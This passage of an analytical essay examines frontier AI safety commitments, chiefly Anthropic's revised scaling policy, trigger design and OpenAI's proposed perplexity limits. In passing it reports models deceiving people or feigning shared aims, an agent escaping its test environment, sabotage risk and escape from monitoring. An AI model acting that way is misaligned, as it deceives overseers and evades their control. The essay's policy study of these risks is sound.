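OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted policies broadly similar to Anthropic's. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to define the thresholds at which risks would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company was to set its own thresholds, with input from governments and others.

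Twelve companies had such policies by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI. The policies influenced California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice, all of which call on developers to set out how they manage catastrophic risks. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that regulation has not come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under stated conditions. If he is right, lawmakers expect companies to have a plan but largely let them decide whether to pause.

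### The first trigger

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The third level, ASL-3, protects mainly against people with modest resources who want help with chemical or biological weapons. It includes classifiers (separate AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers) and stronger security against model theft.

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it could no longer show that the biological risk was low but hadn't shown that it was high. A policy that required proof of danger would not have triggered them.

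Anthropic reports that it put the safeguards in place at reasonable cost, though it needed time to prepare. About 20 months passed between its first policy and the activation of the safeguards. Karnofsky believes the company would not have made its models as resistant to misuse without the policy, because the work involved many teams with other priorities. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

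The security half of the promise was less clear. Some employees thought it required that even a skilled colleague with authorised access be unable to steal a model, while others thought the standard was lower. In the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic amended the policy so that the standard no longer required protection against any sophisticated insiders. Previously, it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's influence. The company argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, not from theft by a few employees. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic was still deciding what the promise required when the time came to keep it.

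### What changed in February 2026

The next safeguards looked much harder to achieve. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would reach the next thresholds within two years. People generally understood the policy to require protection against theft by states at that point. The research organisation RAND describes the highest level of such security as "currently not possible". Karnofsky saw no plausible way to reach the required level in time without pausing development, potentially for years.

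On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of the policy, which removed the implied promise to pause. In earlier versions, Anthropic had publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do, such as maintaining its ASL-3 protections, from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which now includes protecting against theft by states.

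Anthropic gives three main reasons. First, its thresholds were ambiguous, which weakened its case that others should act. Second, the US government was prioritizing competitiveness and growth, and safety had made little progress at the federal level. Third, one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards alone. Anthropic also argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace.

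In place of the promise to pause, Anthropic introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public but non-binding goals, and Risk Reports every three to six months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out what the reports must cover:

- the capabilities of released models, and of internal models that pose significantly greater risks
- the safeguards on those models and how well they work
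- the overall level of risk, and whether the benefits justify it
- any goals in the Roadmap that Anthropic failed to meet

Anthropic must acknowledge a significant risk from its own models even if rivals' models add just as much. If it judges the industry's risk to be high but goes ahead partly because rivals would create that risk anyway, it must explain the comparison. If that argument is a major reason for the decision, the board and a separate trust that helps govern the company must approve the report.

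Much of the old promise to stop is thus now a promise to explain. Williams and Freund think the reports are valuable, particularly because they cover internal models, but note that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The goals have had some effect. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological and chemical safeguards, almost three months ahead of its target.

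### The price of declaring a trigger

Another reason for the change was that the old policy gave Anthropic a motive not to notice that it had reached a threshold. Williams and Freund explain that declaring that it had reached a higher threshold would have led to very costly safeguards or even a pause. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgements, but he worried about the effect of that pressure as models improved.

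A simple calculation shows how the price of a trigger affects the evidence a company demands. Let p be the chance that a model has crossed the threshold, L the loss the company expects if it has crossed and lacks safeguards, and C the cost of declaring the threshold met. Declaring it is worthwhile for the company if

p > C/L

If L is $10 billion and the safeguards cost $1 billion, the company should act once it thinks a crossing is 10 percent likely. If declaring the threshold crossed means a pause that costs $9 billion, the company will wait until it is 90 percent sure, and ambiguous tests like those in biology may never make it that sure. Anthropic's willingness to activate ASL-3 without proof is therefore weak evidence that it would have paused with as little proof.

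Anthropic's AI research threshold, which covered models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company, soon became difficult to judge. Crossing it obliged Anthropic to make a case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing harmful goals of their own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Version 3.0 removed the threshold two weeks later. Anthropic had already volunteered to report on the risk of sabotage by models more capable than Opus 4.5, and it did so for Opus 4.6, so it still did some of the work that crossing the threshold would have required.

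The threshold that replaced it requires AI progress to double in speed, with the automation of research plausibly among the causes. In the policy's example, computing power and better algorithms together bring a ninefold gain in a normal year. At double speed, one year would bring two years' progress, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that Anthropic reported in August that progress had sped up by a factor of less than two. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. In the policy's illustration, a factor of 1.97 would give a 76-fold gain and a factor of two an 81-fold gain, a difference too small to measure with confidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July, although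 it agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of that date was low. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic hadn't crossed it.

On 10 November Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold in an amended prospectus, a document a company files before selling shares to the public. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Eight days earlier it had warned that it might be about to meet the threshold, and admitted that it had noticed an earlier significant acceleration only afterwards.

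This is what one would expect if a company declares a threshold met more readily when doing so commits it to less. Under the current policy, meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to security research, fuller records of AI development, tests of its models' behaviour and outside review, but not to a halt. Another possible explanation is that progress has become fast enough to make clear that the threshold has been met. A company selling shares also has to disclose risks in its filing, and may benefit from telling investors that its AI speeds up its research. Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026) relays a warning from TechCrunch that such a filing is both disclosure and marketing.

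Anthropic acted on a forecast rather than wait for data that would arrive only after the acceleration. But outsiders can't easily check a forecast. Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from publishing some of its predictions for future models. The company said it had redacted information that could help other developers move faster.

### The charge of a broken promise

Many people had understood Anthropic's original policy as a binding promise. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, one critic writes that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it was later tempted to abandon it, and had told the critic to hold Anthropic to its thresholds. The critic therefore considers the revision a meaningful breach, even though the text had always allowed changes. The critic had also warned employees that protection against state hackers was unachievable,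 and says they dismissed the warning.

Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression it gave. But he argues that people should judge a revision on its merits, because a company that makes commitments years ahead may commit to the wrong thing. In his view, a pause by Anthropic alone would have made it look alarmist and helped its rivals raise money and recruit. He also thinks that abandoning the promise just as it began to constrain the company would have set a worse example than changing it early.

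Williams and Freund largely accept this reasoning, but they think the revision makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises. A pause could also have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have prompted others to act.

Much of this dispute depends on how rivals would respond to a pause. Karnofsky thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity, so he doesn't regard the race as a coordination problem or a prisoner's dilemma. Those companies would resemble players who contribute nothing whatever the others do, and a promise can't persuade them to hold back. If other developers would restrain themselves once they trusted Anthropic to do the same, the loss of trust matters more. The students in Magdeburg may have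 cooperated less because they had learned in practice rounds that others break their pledges, and developers could draw a similar lesson from this episode.

Anthropic later held back without having promised to. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that on 30 November the company announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. Its policy doesn't include such a pause among the measures for the research threshold. The critics' fear that Anthropic would simply press ahead has so far been too pessimistic about releases. On development, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, supports slowing down but calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", adding that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely.

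### Exceptions for what rivals do

Anthropic's promise had always been conditional. The 2023 version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version widened the exception to cover any rival that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to press the US government to act.

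Williams and Freund explain that version 3.0 reversed the starting point. Anthropic used to start with demanding safeguards, which it could relax if rivals didn't follow. It now starts with more modest safeguards and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic lists three situations, two of which concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the research threshold.

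| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay development if necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no rival soon will | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those rivals' overall reduction of risk | Yes |
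| A rival has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

None of these promises requires a developer to delay when it is in a close race with even one careless rival, which is when the race models predict the most danger. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but doesn't commit to it. If every developer made only the second promise, each could wait for the others to go first.

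Shared test results could help determine whether the first two promises apply, since both require good evidence about Anthropic's rivals, which the company expects it often won't have. A trustworthy report that all the leading developers had contained the risks of their most capable models would oblige Anthropic to match them, with a delay if necessary. News that a rival had caught up would end the obligation that comes with a lead.

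According to the 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper, the other two leading companies wrote their triggers differently. OpenAI rated models from low to critical in four areas of risk, after taking safeguards into account. It could deploy only models rated medium or below and continue developing only those rated high or below. Google DeepMind named critical capability levels but decided case by case which safeguards each one required. If a model reached a warning level before safeguards were ready, the company would put it on hold or use additional measures, such as more precise tests. This approach gave Google DeepMind more room to avoid a halt than OpenAI's rule allowed, but it gave outsiders a less clear standard.

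The paper also suggests an escape clause for voluntary promises, which would let a developer stop complying if a rival that doesn't comply is close to building more capable models. METR's original proposal had a stricter version that required a developer using the clause to tell its employees, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky now doubts that such an announcement would cause much alarm, because he expects developers to suspect danger long before they can convince anyone else of it.

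### Have the triggers moved?

A developer can avoid breaking its promises by changing those that become inconvenient. One proposed check is a retroactive if-then commitment, in which developers act as if they had promised what people think a careful developer would have promised several years ago. For example, a careful developer might have promised in 2020 to pause if an AI system deceived people or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done such things, so under this commitment developers would now have to pause until safety researchers agreed on a remedy and developers implemented it.

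This check suffers from hindsight, because anyone who makes up a 2020 promise today knows what has happened since and can choose a trigger that has already been met. Some early fears may also have been mistaken. Promises that a company actually made are better evidence. Anthropic publishes old versions of its commitments, and they show several changes to its triggers for AI systems that act on their own or speed up AI research.

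| Date | Trigger or change |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | A model that can copy itself and adapt without human help triggers stricter safeguards |
| October 2024 | The same ability triggers only further tests and faster preparation, and Anthropic adds a threshold for AI research |
| March 2025 | Anthropic splits that threshold in two: automating an entry-level researcher's work, and dramatically speeding up AI progress |
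| February 2026 | A single threshold replaces both: two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace in one year |
| April 2026 | Anthropic specifies that AI capabilities must advance twice as fast, so doubling researchers' productivity isn't enough |
| July 2026 | Anthropic specifies that AI's contribution doesn't count if overall progress is steady or slowing |

Some of these changes seem to reflect what Anthropic had learned. In 2024 it explained that a model's ability to copy itself, at the level originally considered, didn't require ASL-3 safeguards. The July change also makes sense, since the threshold is meant to detect AI research that keeps getting faster. But the timing is awkward, because Anthropic removed the entry-level threshold just when it was struggling to rule out having crossed it, and made the July change a week before the date by which METR thinks it had plausibly crossed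 the new one. Anthropic was at least open about these changes, and its *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes a section on them.

GPT-6.2 Astra meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber abilities. Under its old 2024 commitment, the company could have released the model only if safeguards lowered that rating two levels, to Medium. AISI tested the model without those safeguards, so its results don't show whether they lower the rating that far.

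Anthropic may change its triggers again. It told investors in early November 2026 that it might rewrite its policy, although its policy page still listed version 3.4 as current when it was updated on 2 December. Anthropic also plans to publish a framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

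## Designing commitments for groups that act late

Under an if-then commitment, a developer can keep its word and still do nothing until a test finds the dangerous capability. Players in the threshold games could wait and still succeed because they knew how much they could give in each remaining round. But a developer that starts building a safeguard only when its model turns out to be dangerous may not have time to finish it. The trigger therefore has to come before the danger, and a developer can estimate how far before.

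### Where the trigger has to sit

Let Kmin be the lowest plausible danger threshold. Safeguards should be working by the time the best model gets there. Suppose capability grows by g points a month, people take d months to decide that a model has met the trigger, and the safeguard has a lead time of L months. Capability then grows by g × (L + d) between the test result and the working safeguard. The test may also score the model as much as e points too low. The highest safe trigger is

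T = Kmin − g × (L + d) − e

Take some invented numbers: a lowest plausible threshold of 100, growth of 2 points a month, six months of lead time, two months to decide and an error of 5 points. Then

T = 100 − 2 × (6 + 2) − 5 = 79

At worst, a model that scores 79 has a true capability of 84. By the time the developer decides to act, the best model is at 88, and capability reaches 100 just as the safeguard starts working. If the developer had waited for a score of 100, the safeguard would have started working when capability was between 116 and 121, up to ten and a half months after danger began.

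| Change to the example | Trigger |
|---|---|
| None | 79 |
| Capability grows by 4 points a month | 63 |
| The decision takes four months | 75 |
| Developers test only every three months | 73 |
| The safeguard needs only one month of further work | 89 |
| Development stops while the developer builds the safeguard | 91 |

The trigger is most sensitive to growth, because each extra point of monthly growth lowers it by eight points. If growth doubled after a developer had written 79 into its policy, the safeguard could arrive four months late. METR's finding that OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall about seven times as fast in 2026 suggests that developers should plan for the fastest plausible growth as well as the lowest plausible threshold. Deciding that a threshold has been crossed could also realistically take four months. METR thinks Anthropic had plausibly crossed its AI research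 threshold by 15 July, and the company declared it crossed on 10 November.

The last row shows that a developer can set the trigger 12 points higher if it is willing to stop for six months while it builds the safeguard. A developer that wants to avoid stopping should therefore prefer an earlier trigger.

Barrett and Dannenberg apply similar reasoning to the climate. Polar ice sheets seem to have tipped in the past when carbon dioxide was between 350 and 550 parts per million. If the loss is large enough, countries acting together would do best to stay at 350, the bottom of the range. Countries acting separately are likely to go past 550 unless the uncertainty is small enough. The trigger formula likewise gives when a group ought to act, which may be well before its members want to.

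Procrastination makes this worse because the time people take to decide isn't fixed. In the evolutionary simulations, players came to wait until the last moment when the group could still succeed. A developer that knows its trigger includes a 5-point margin for error may come to treat that margin as room to delay.

The formula can also give a trigger that the best models have already passed. If the danger threshold could be as low as 90, the trigger in the example falls to 69. Developers whose models score 75 should already be building safeguards, and a promise to act if a capability appears would only postpone that work.

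### What supports each design choice

None of the threshold experiments described earlier let players make promises that took effect at a trigger. The evidence for particular designs is therefore indirect, and some designs have little more than a sensible argument to support them.

| Design choice | Best support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier trigger with a safety margin | Theory and proposals | Developers will often act before they need to |
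| Intermediate targets | Experiment | They changed the timing of contributions more than the chance of success |
| Safeguards unless a developer shows the capability is absent | Proposals and one company's practice | No test can prove absence |
| Preparation before any trigger | Theory and companies' experience | The work may prove unnecessary |
| Fresh pledges after each new signal | Experiment, but only a correlation | Developers can use a renewal to weaken a promise |
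| Promises conditional on other developers' promises | Proposals and some theory | A single holdout may release everyone |
| Penalties that don't depend on the danger threshold | Theory and the ozone treaty | Someone must detect violations and impose the penalty |

The formula gives a way to size the buffer that the Carnegie Endowment paper proposes, but the result goes out of date. A margin recalculated after every major model might have served Anthropic better than the fixed one it dropped.

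Intermediate targets could reveal procrastination before it does harm. In the example, a developer that responds to a score of 79 should have finished half of the safeguard by the time scores reach 89. If it has barely started, other developers and governments can see the problem with three months left. In Milinski and colleagues' experiment, though, players who missed the halfway target put their money at risk. Without a penalty for missing it, a target may not even change when developers act.

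#### Who has to prove what

A policy can require safeguards once tests show that a capability is present, or until tests show that it is absent. The choice matters a lot when tests are ambiguous. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a model has a dangerous capability. A test detects the capability in 80 percent of the models that have it, and wrongly reports it in 10 percent of those that don't. The chance that this model has the capability is then 77 percent after a positive result and 9 percent after a negative one.

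If the policy requires safeguards only when the developer is at least 90 percent sure the capability is present, neither result triggers them. If it requires safeguards until the chance falls below 5 percent, they are required after either result. Under the 5 percent rule, a developer that wants to avoid the expense has a reason to test again after a negative result, since a second, independent negative would lower the chance to 2 percent. Under the 90 percent rule, the same developer has a reason to stop testing after one positive result.

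The second rule suits a group that acts late because it keeps safeguards on while people argue. Anthropic followed something like it in May 2025, when it activated safeguards because it could no longer rule out a biological risk. But the policy has to state how much doubt it allows. According to the Carnegie Endowment paper, it will probably never be possible to fully rule out that a model has a dangerous capability, so a rule that demanded proof of absence would in effect require safeguards on every model.

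#### Preparing before the trigger

Preparation is the easiest of these measures for a developer to justify in its own interest. Suppose early work on a safeguard costs $100 million and would spare the developer a six-month halt costing $1 billion. The work is worth its cost if the developer thinks it has more than a 10 percent chance of reaching the trigger. The developer can justify the work without an agreement with rivals or an estimate of the harm to anyone else.

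Companies have found that such promises prompt early work. Anthropic, quoted in the Carnegie Endowment paper, said that several of its teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of finishing safeguards in time. The paper suggests turning capability forecasts into a schedule of the protections a company must have by each year. The incentive is much weaker if a company thinks it could rewrite the promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026, instead of halting.

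The models of timing give another reason to prepare. In these models, waiting was the best strategy only when the loss came at a known time and the risk fell sharply past a threshold. Developers don't know when the loss might come or how the risk falls, so they can't assume that waiting is safe.

#### Promises that depend on other people

Fresh pledges are worth asking for because pledges made after a warning predicted later contributions better than earlier ones did, though the experiments don't show that renewing a pledge caused anyone to contribute more. A renewal date also gives a developer an opportunity to weaken its pledge, so an agreement could keep the old pledge in force until the developer has published a new one and explained any part that is less strict.

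Conditional promises can help when developers would hold back if they trusted others to do the same. Suppose each of five developers is willing to slow down if at least three others do. If each waits for three others to slow down first, none will. But they could all sign a promise that takes effect only when four have signed, so none would risk slowing down alone. This solves the coordination problem, but it doesn't restrain a developer that would rather race whatever the others do.

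The escape clauses in the Carnegie Endowment paper instead start with restraint, which a developer may drop if an unrestrained rival gets close to overtaking it. That is probably the better starting point for a group prone to delay, since restraint continues if nobody makes a decision. But one reckless rival could release all the others from restraint, so the clause needs a strict test of what counts as "close".

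### Penalties that work when nobody knows the threshold

All of these promises are easier to keep if breaking them has serious consequences. Barrett and Dannenberg describe the catastrophe as a punishment imposed by nature, which deters players who know where the threshold is but has much less effect when they don't. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that countries punish one another instead, as with the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol.

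In their game, a penalty of more than €10.00 for anyone who bought fewer than 20 chips would make it worthwhile to pay in full, whatever each player believed about the danger. The full 20 chips cost €11.00 and return €1.00 to their buyer, so even a player who was sure that no threshold existed could gain at most €10.00 by buying nothing. A player who cut back while the others paid for complete safety gained less, €1.20 with a range of 140 to 160 chips and €8.00 with a range of 100 to 200.

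This is a big advantage for AI, where some developers doubt that there is any catastrophe to avoid. Arguments about evidence may never persuade them, but losing suppliers or customers would cost them money whatever they believe. Countries in an agreement might, for example, refuse to sell advanced chips to developers outside it, or bar those developers' products from their own markets.

The case for trade restrictions rests on theory and on the success of one treaty, since Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment included no penalties. Such restrictions would also be harder to apply to AI. A country with its own chips and a large home market could withstand a boycott, and restrictions also hurt the countries that impose them. According to the Carnegie Endowment paper, complete enforcement of any set of AI rules is likely to be extremely hard, and partial enforcement could put responsible developers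 at a disadvantage. The paper nevertheless concludes that voluntary promises won't be enough in the long run, and that regulation and probably international coordination will have to back them.

Penalties also require a rule that outsiders can check. Outsiders need to know whether a developer has crossed the agreed line, but not where danger begins.

### False alarms, cost and lost trust

A trigger based on the lowest plausible threshold will usually be too early. Suppose capability grows 2 points a month and danger is equally likely to begin anywhere from 100 to 140. Safeguards that are working when capability reaches 100 will be ready, on average, ten months before developers need them.

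Developers could instead aim to have the safeguards ready at 120. That would save ten months of running costs, but there would be a 50 percent chance that danger began first, in which case the gap would average five months. If the safeguards cost $20 million a month to run, the later date saves $200 million and adds an expected two and a half months of unprotected danger. The early date is therefore better if each unprotected month does more than $80 million of expected harm. An 8 percent monthly chance of a $1 billion catastrophe, the level of property damage in California's law, would reach that threshold. A company that bears only part of the harm will still be tempted to choose the later date.

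An early trigger is easier to accept if it requires only inexpensive measures. In the example, a developer could start building safeguards at a score of 79 and promise to stop development at 91 if they weren't ready. The 12 points between the two triggers equal six months of growth, which is the safeguard's lead time. The developer would therefore have to stop only if it started late, so it would bear the consequences of its own delay.

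Developers could also repeat a test to confirm an alarming result before they act on it. This reduces false alarms, but each month it takes lowers the safe trigger by 2 points, so repeating the test while the early work goes ahead makes more sense.

Trust is harder to measure. People may ignore a third warning if no danger followed the first two, but developers can limit this loss of trust by saying in advance how often they expect an early trigger to prove unnecessary. If they have said that danger is probably further off, a year without incident doesn't discredit them.

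They can also begin with safeguards that would be useful anyway. The Carnegie Endowment paper points out that many threats call for the same protections, such as strong security against model theft, and that these may help against risks nobody has thought of yet. A company that improves its security a year early has wasted much less than one that halts training a year early. The paper also warns that triggers don't suit every risk. Some harms build up through many small incidents, so no single observation shows when to act.

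### A shared limit on perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed limits that would apply before anyone had observed a particular danger. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage from Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist. Developers would agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His example of a suitable milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow.

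Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities when log-perplexity, the loss that developers measure during pretraining, falls to between about 0.68 and 0.70. A model that gives each successive piece of text a probability of 50 percent has roughly that loss. He doesn't know what the capabilities will be, and says that developers may not be testing for them. His uncertainty is a good reason to use a general measure, since people writing an if-then commitment can name only the dangers they have imagined.

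The limit would also suit a group that acts late, because developers can forecast loss before they train a model. The trigger formula also applies, but the trigger must be above the limit because loss falls as models improve. METR calculated that OpenAI's loss fell by 0.156 a year after February 2026. At that rate, loss would fall by about 0.10 during eight months of deciding and building. To be ready when loss reaches 0.70, developers would have to start when it is about 0.80. At the earlier rate of 0.022 a year, they could have waited until it was about 0.715.

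On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, expanded on the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), those limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

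Altman and Brockman argue that the rules must be shared so that careful developers don't fall behind. When an agent escaped its test environment in September, OpenAI paused work on its strongest models, by its own account "at a real competitive cost". But as Constantin notes, their post leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obeyed it and what would happen to one that didn't.

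Those omissions matter because an agreed limit gives developers no new reason to stop unless crossing it carries a penalty. The limit would give them a known number to aim for, like the 150 chips in Barrett and Dannenberg's game. But in the game, a group that fell one chip short lost €15 per player, while a developer whose model's loss falls to 0.69 may face no consequence when the agreed limit is 0.70.

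#### What the measure misses

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) gives the details.

Loss doesn't measure what models gain from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored lower on Anthropic's overall measure of capability, 137 compared with 149. A limit on loss could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, hardly differed in pretraining strength. A cap on loss set at GPT-4's level in 2023 would have allowed most of OpenAI's progress until late 2025.

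Kaplan's other two objections concern how developers would respond. They could change their training in ways that made the loss look worse without weakening the model, which would have almost no downside for them. The limit could also lead them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from their developers' intentions. Anthropic trains models on thousands of simulated tasks, called reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

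*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of gaming. A model that never produces the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its loss on any text containing a Z is infinite. The model would comply with any limit on how low its loss could go, and could still be extremely capable. An auditor would easily notice this trick, but subtler ones might look like ordinary research decisions. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities that its developer had hidden.

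Even honestly reported figures are hard to compare. Models process text in pieces called tokens, and Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. If one divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,600, their losses per token are 0.77 and 0.63, and only the second model would be past a limit of 0.70. OpenAI employees replied that it wouldn't be hard to adjust for this, and they seem to be right, since developers could divide the total loss by the number of characters instead. Mowshowitz adds that figures from one company's successive models are useful even before anyone can compare companies.

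#### Whether an imperfect limit is worth having

A limit on loss wouldn't stop progress, but it might slow it considerably. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that it would roughly halve the pace at most. In the invented example, halving growth from 2 points a month to 1 would raise the safe trigger from 79 to 87. The limit would also fit Amodei's aim in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which is to slow progress to a pace that would still seem fast.

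Ivanov studied models from a period when nobody capped loss. Developers under a cap would have more reason to improve everything else, so the slowdown could be smaller. Larsen and colleagues think that further training alone may be enough to turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers, which could then build even more capable systems despite the cap.

A limit may also create danger when it ends, because researchers can keep discovering better training methods while the limit stops them from using the results. If a limit lasts a year and the unused discoveries add 2 points of capability for each month it holds, capability could jump by 24 points in a single generation of models when it ends. A trigger based on steady growth of 2 points a month would then be useless, because a model could go from well below the trigger to past the danger threshold in one step. A thief or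 a company that broke the agreement could make a similar jump before the limit ends.

Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal because most ways of slowing AI let some unused progress build up, and the delay does net harm only if faster progress later outweighs the time gained. They want a reasonable third party to judge compliance, and would prefer a version that also limited research on pretraining methods. They expect the rules to improve as people catch the more blatant attempts to get round them.

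Developers could limit computing power instead of capabilities. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman prefers caps on computing power, or failing that a compulsory delay before deployment. A cap on computing power doesn't depend on what a model can do, so developers can tell when it applies without testing the model. But a METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz considers perplexity much better than computing power alone, because a large part of AI progress seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

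Kaplan would track three things alongside loss: overall capability after all training, the ability to escape monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica also thinks AI's share of the work on new models, and people's ability to monitor them, deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance scores. A limit based on several measures would be harder to game than one based on loss alone, but it would give developers more to argue about, further delaying a decision. A rule that applies as soon as any one measure crosses its threshold would avoid that problem but cause more false alarms.

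### Banning a capability before anyone observes it

An outright ban goes further than either an if-then commitment or an evolving limit. It needs no trigger, because it forbids developers from building the capability at all. Davidmanheim thinks the right starting point is a halt to all training until developers have agreed on rules, because the risk is so large and uncertain.

A ban has a clear advantage for groups that act late, because development stays stopped while people argue. Under an if-then commitment, a developer benefits from finding that it hasn't reached the trigger, and development continues as long as there is doubt. The trigger formula can also lead to a halt. If the best models already score 85, the safe trigger is 79, and no safeguards are under way, the cautious response is to start work on safeguards at once and stop development before scores reach 91.

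A ban on a capability can have the same flaw as a late trigger. If the law forbids models that can carry out a certain kind of attack, regulators may learn that a developer has broken it only by testing the finished model. To work in advance, a ban has to cover something observable earlier, such as the computing power used in a training run or the way a company conducts its research. Kaplan, for instance, writes that developers must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight. A law could forbid that practice before anyone knows how capable the resulting system would be.

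A developer that sees a 5 percent chance of danger gives up little by signing an if-then commitment, but a ban would impose its full burden immediately. Such developers would resist, so the ban would need penalties strong enough to make them comply. However, violations of a ban on large training runs would be easier to define than violations of a limit that depended on contested measurements.

Banning a capability also assumes that danger depends on the capability alone. Amodei argues that the risk depends heavily on developers' choices, including how they train and test models and whether they hold one back when something looks wrong. Safeguards can therefore raise K. A permanent ban would give up the benefits of a system that better safeguards might have made safe, whereas an evolving limit could let developers build it later.

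That advantage depends on being able to tell when it is safe to go further. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone knows how to get strong evidence of this, or will find a way soon. Without such evidence, a limit that loosens at an agreed milestone may loosen too early, and a ban that ends only on proof of safety may last a very long time.
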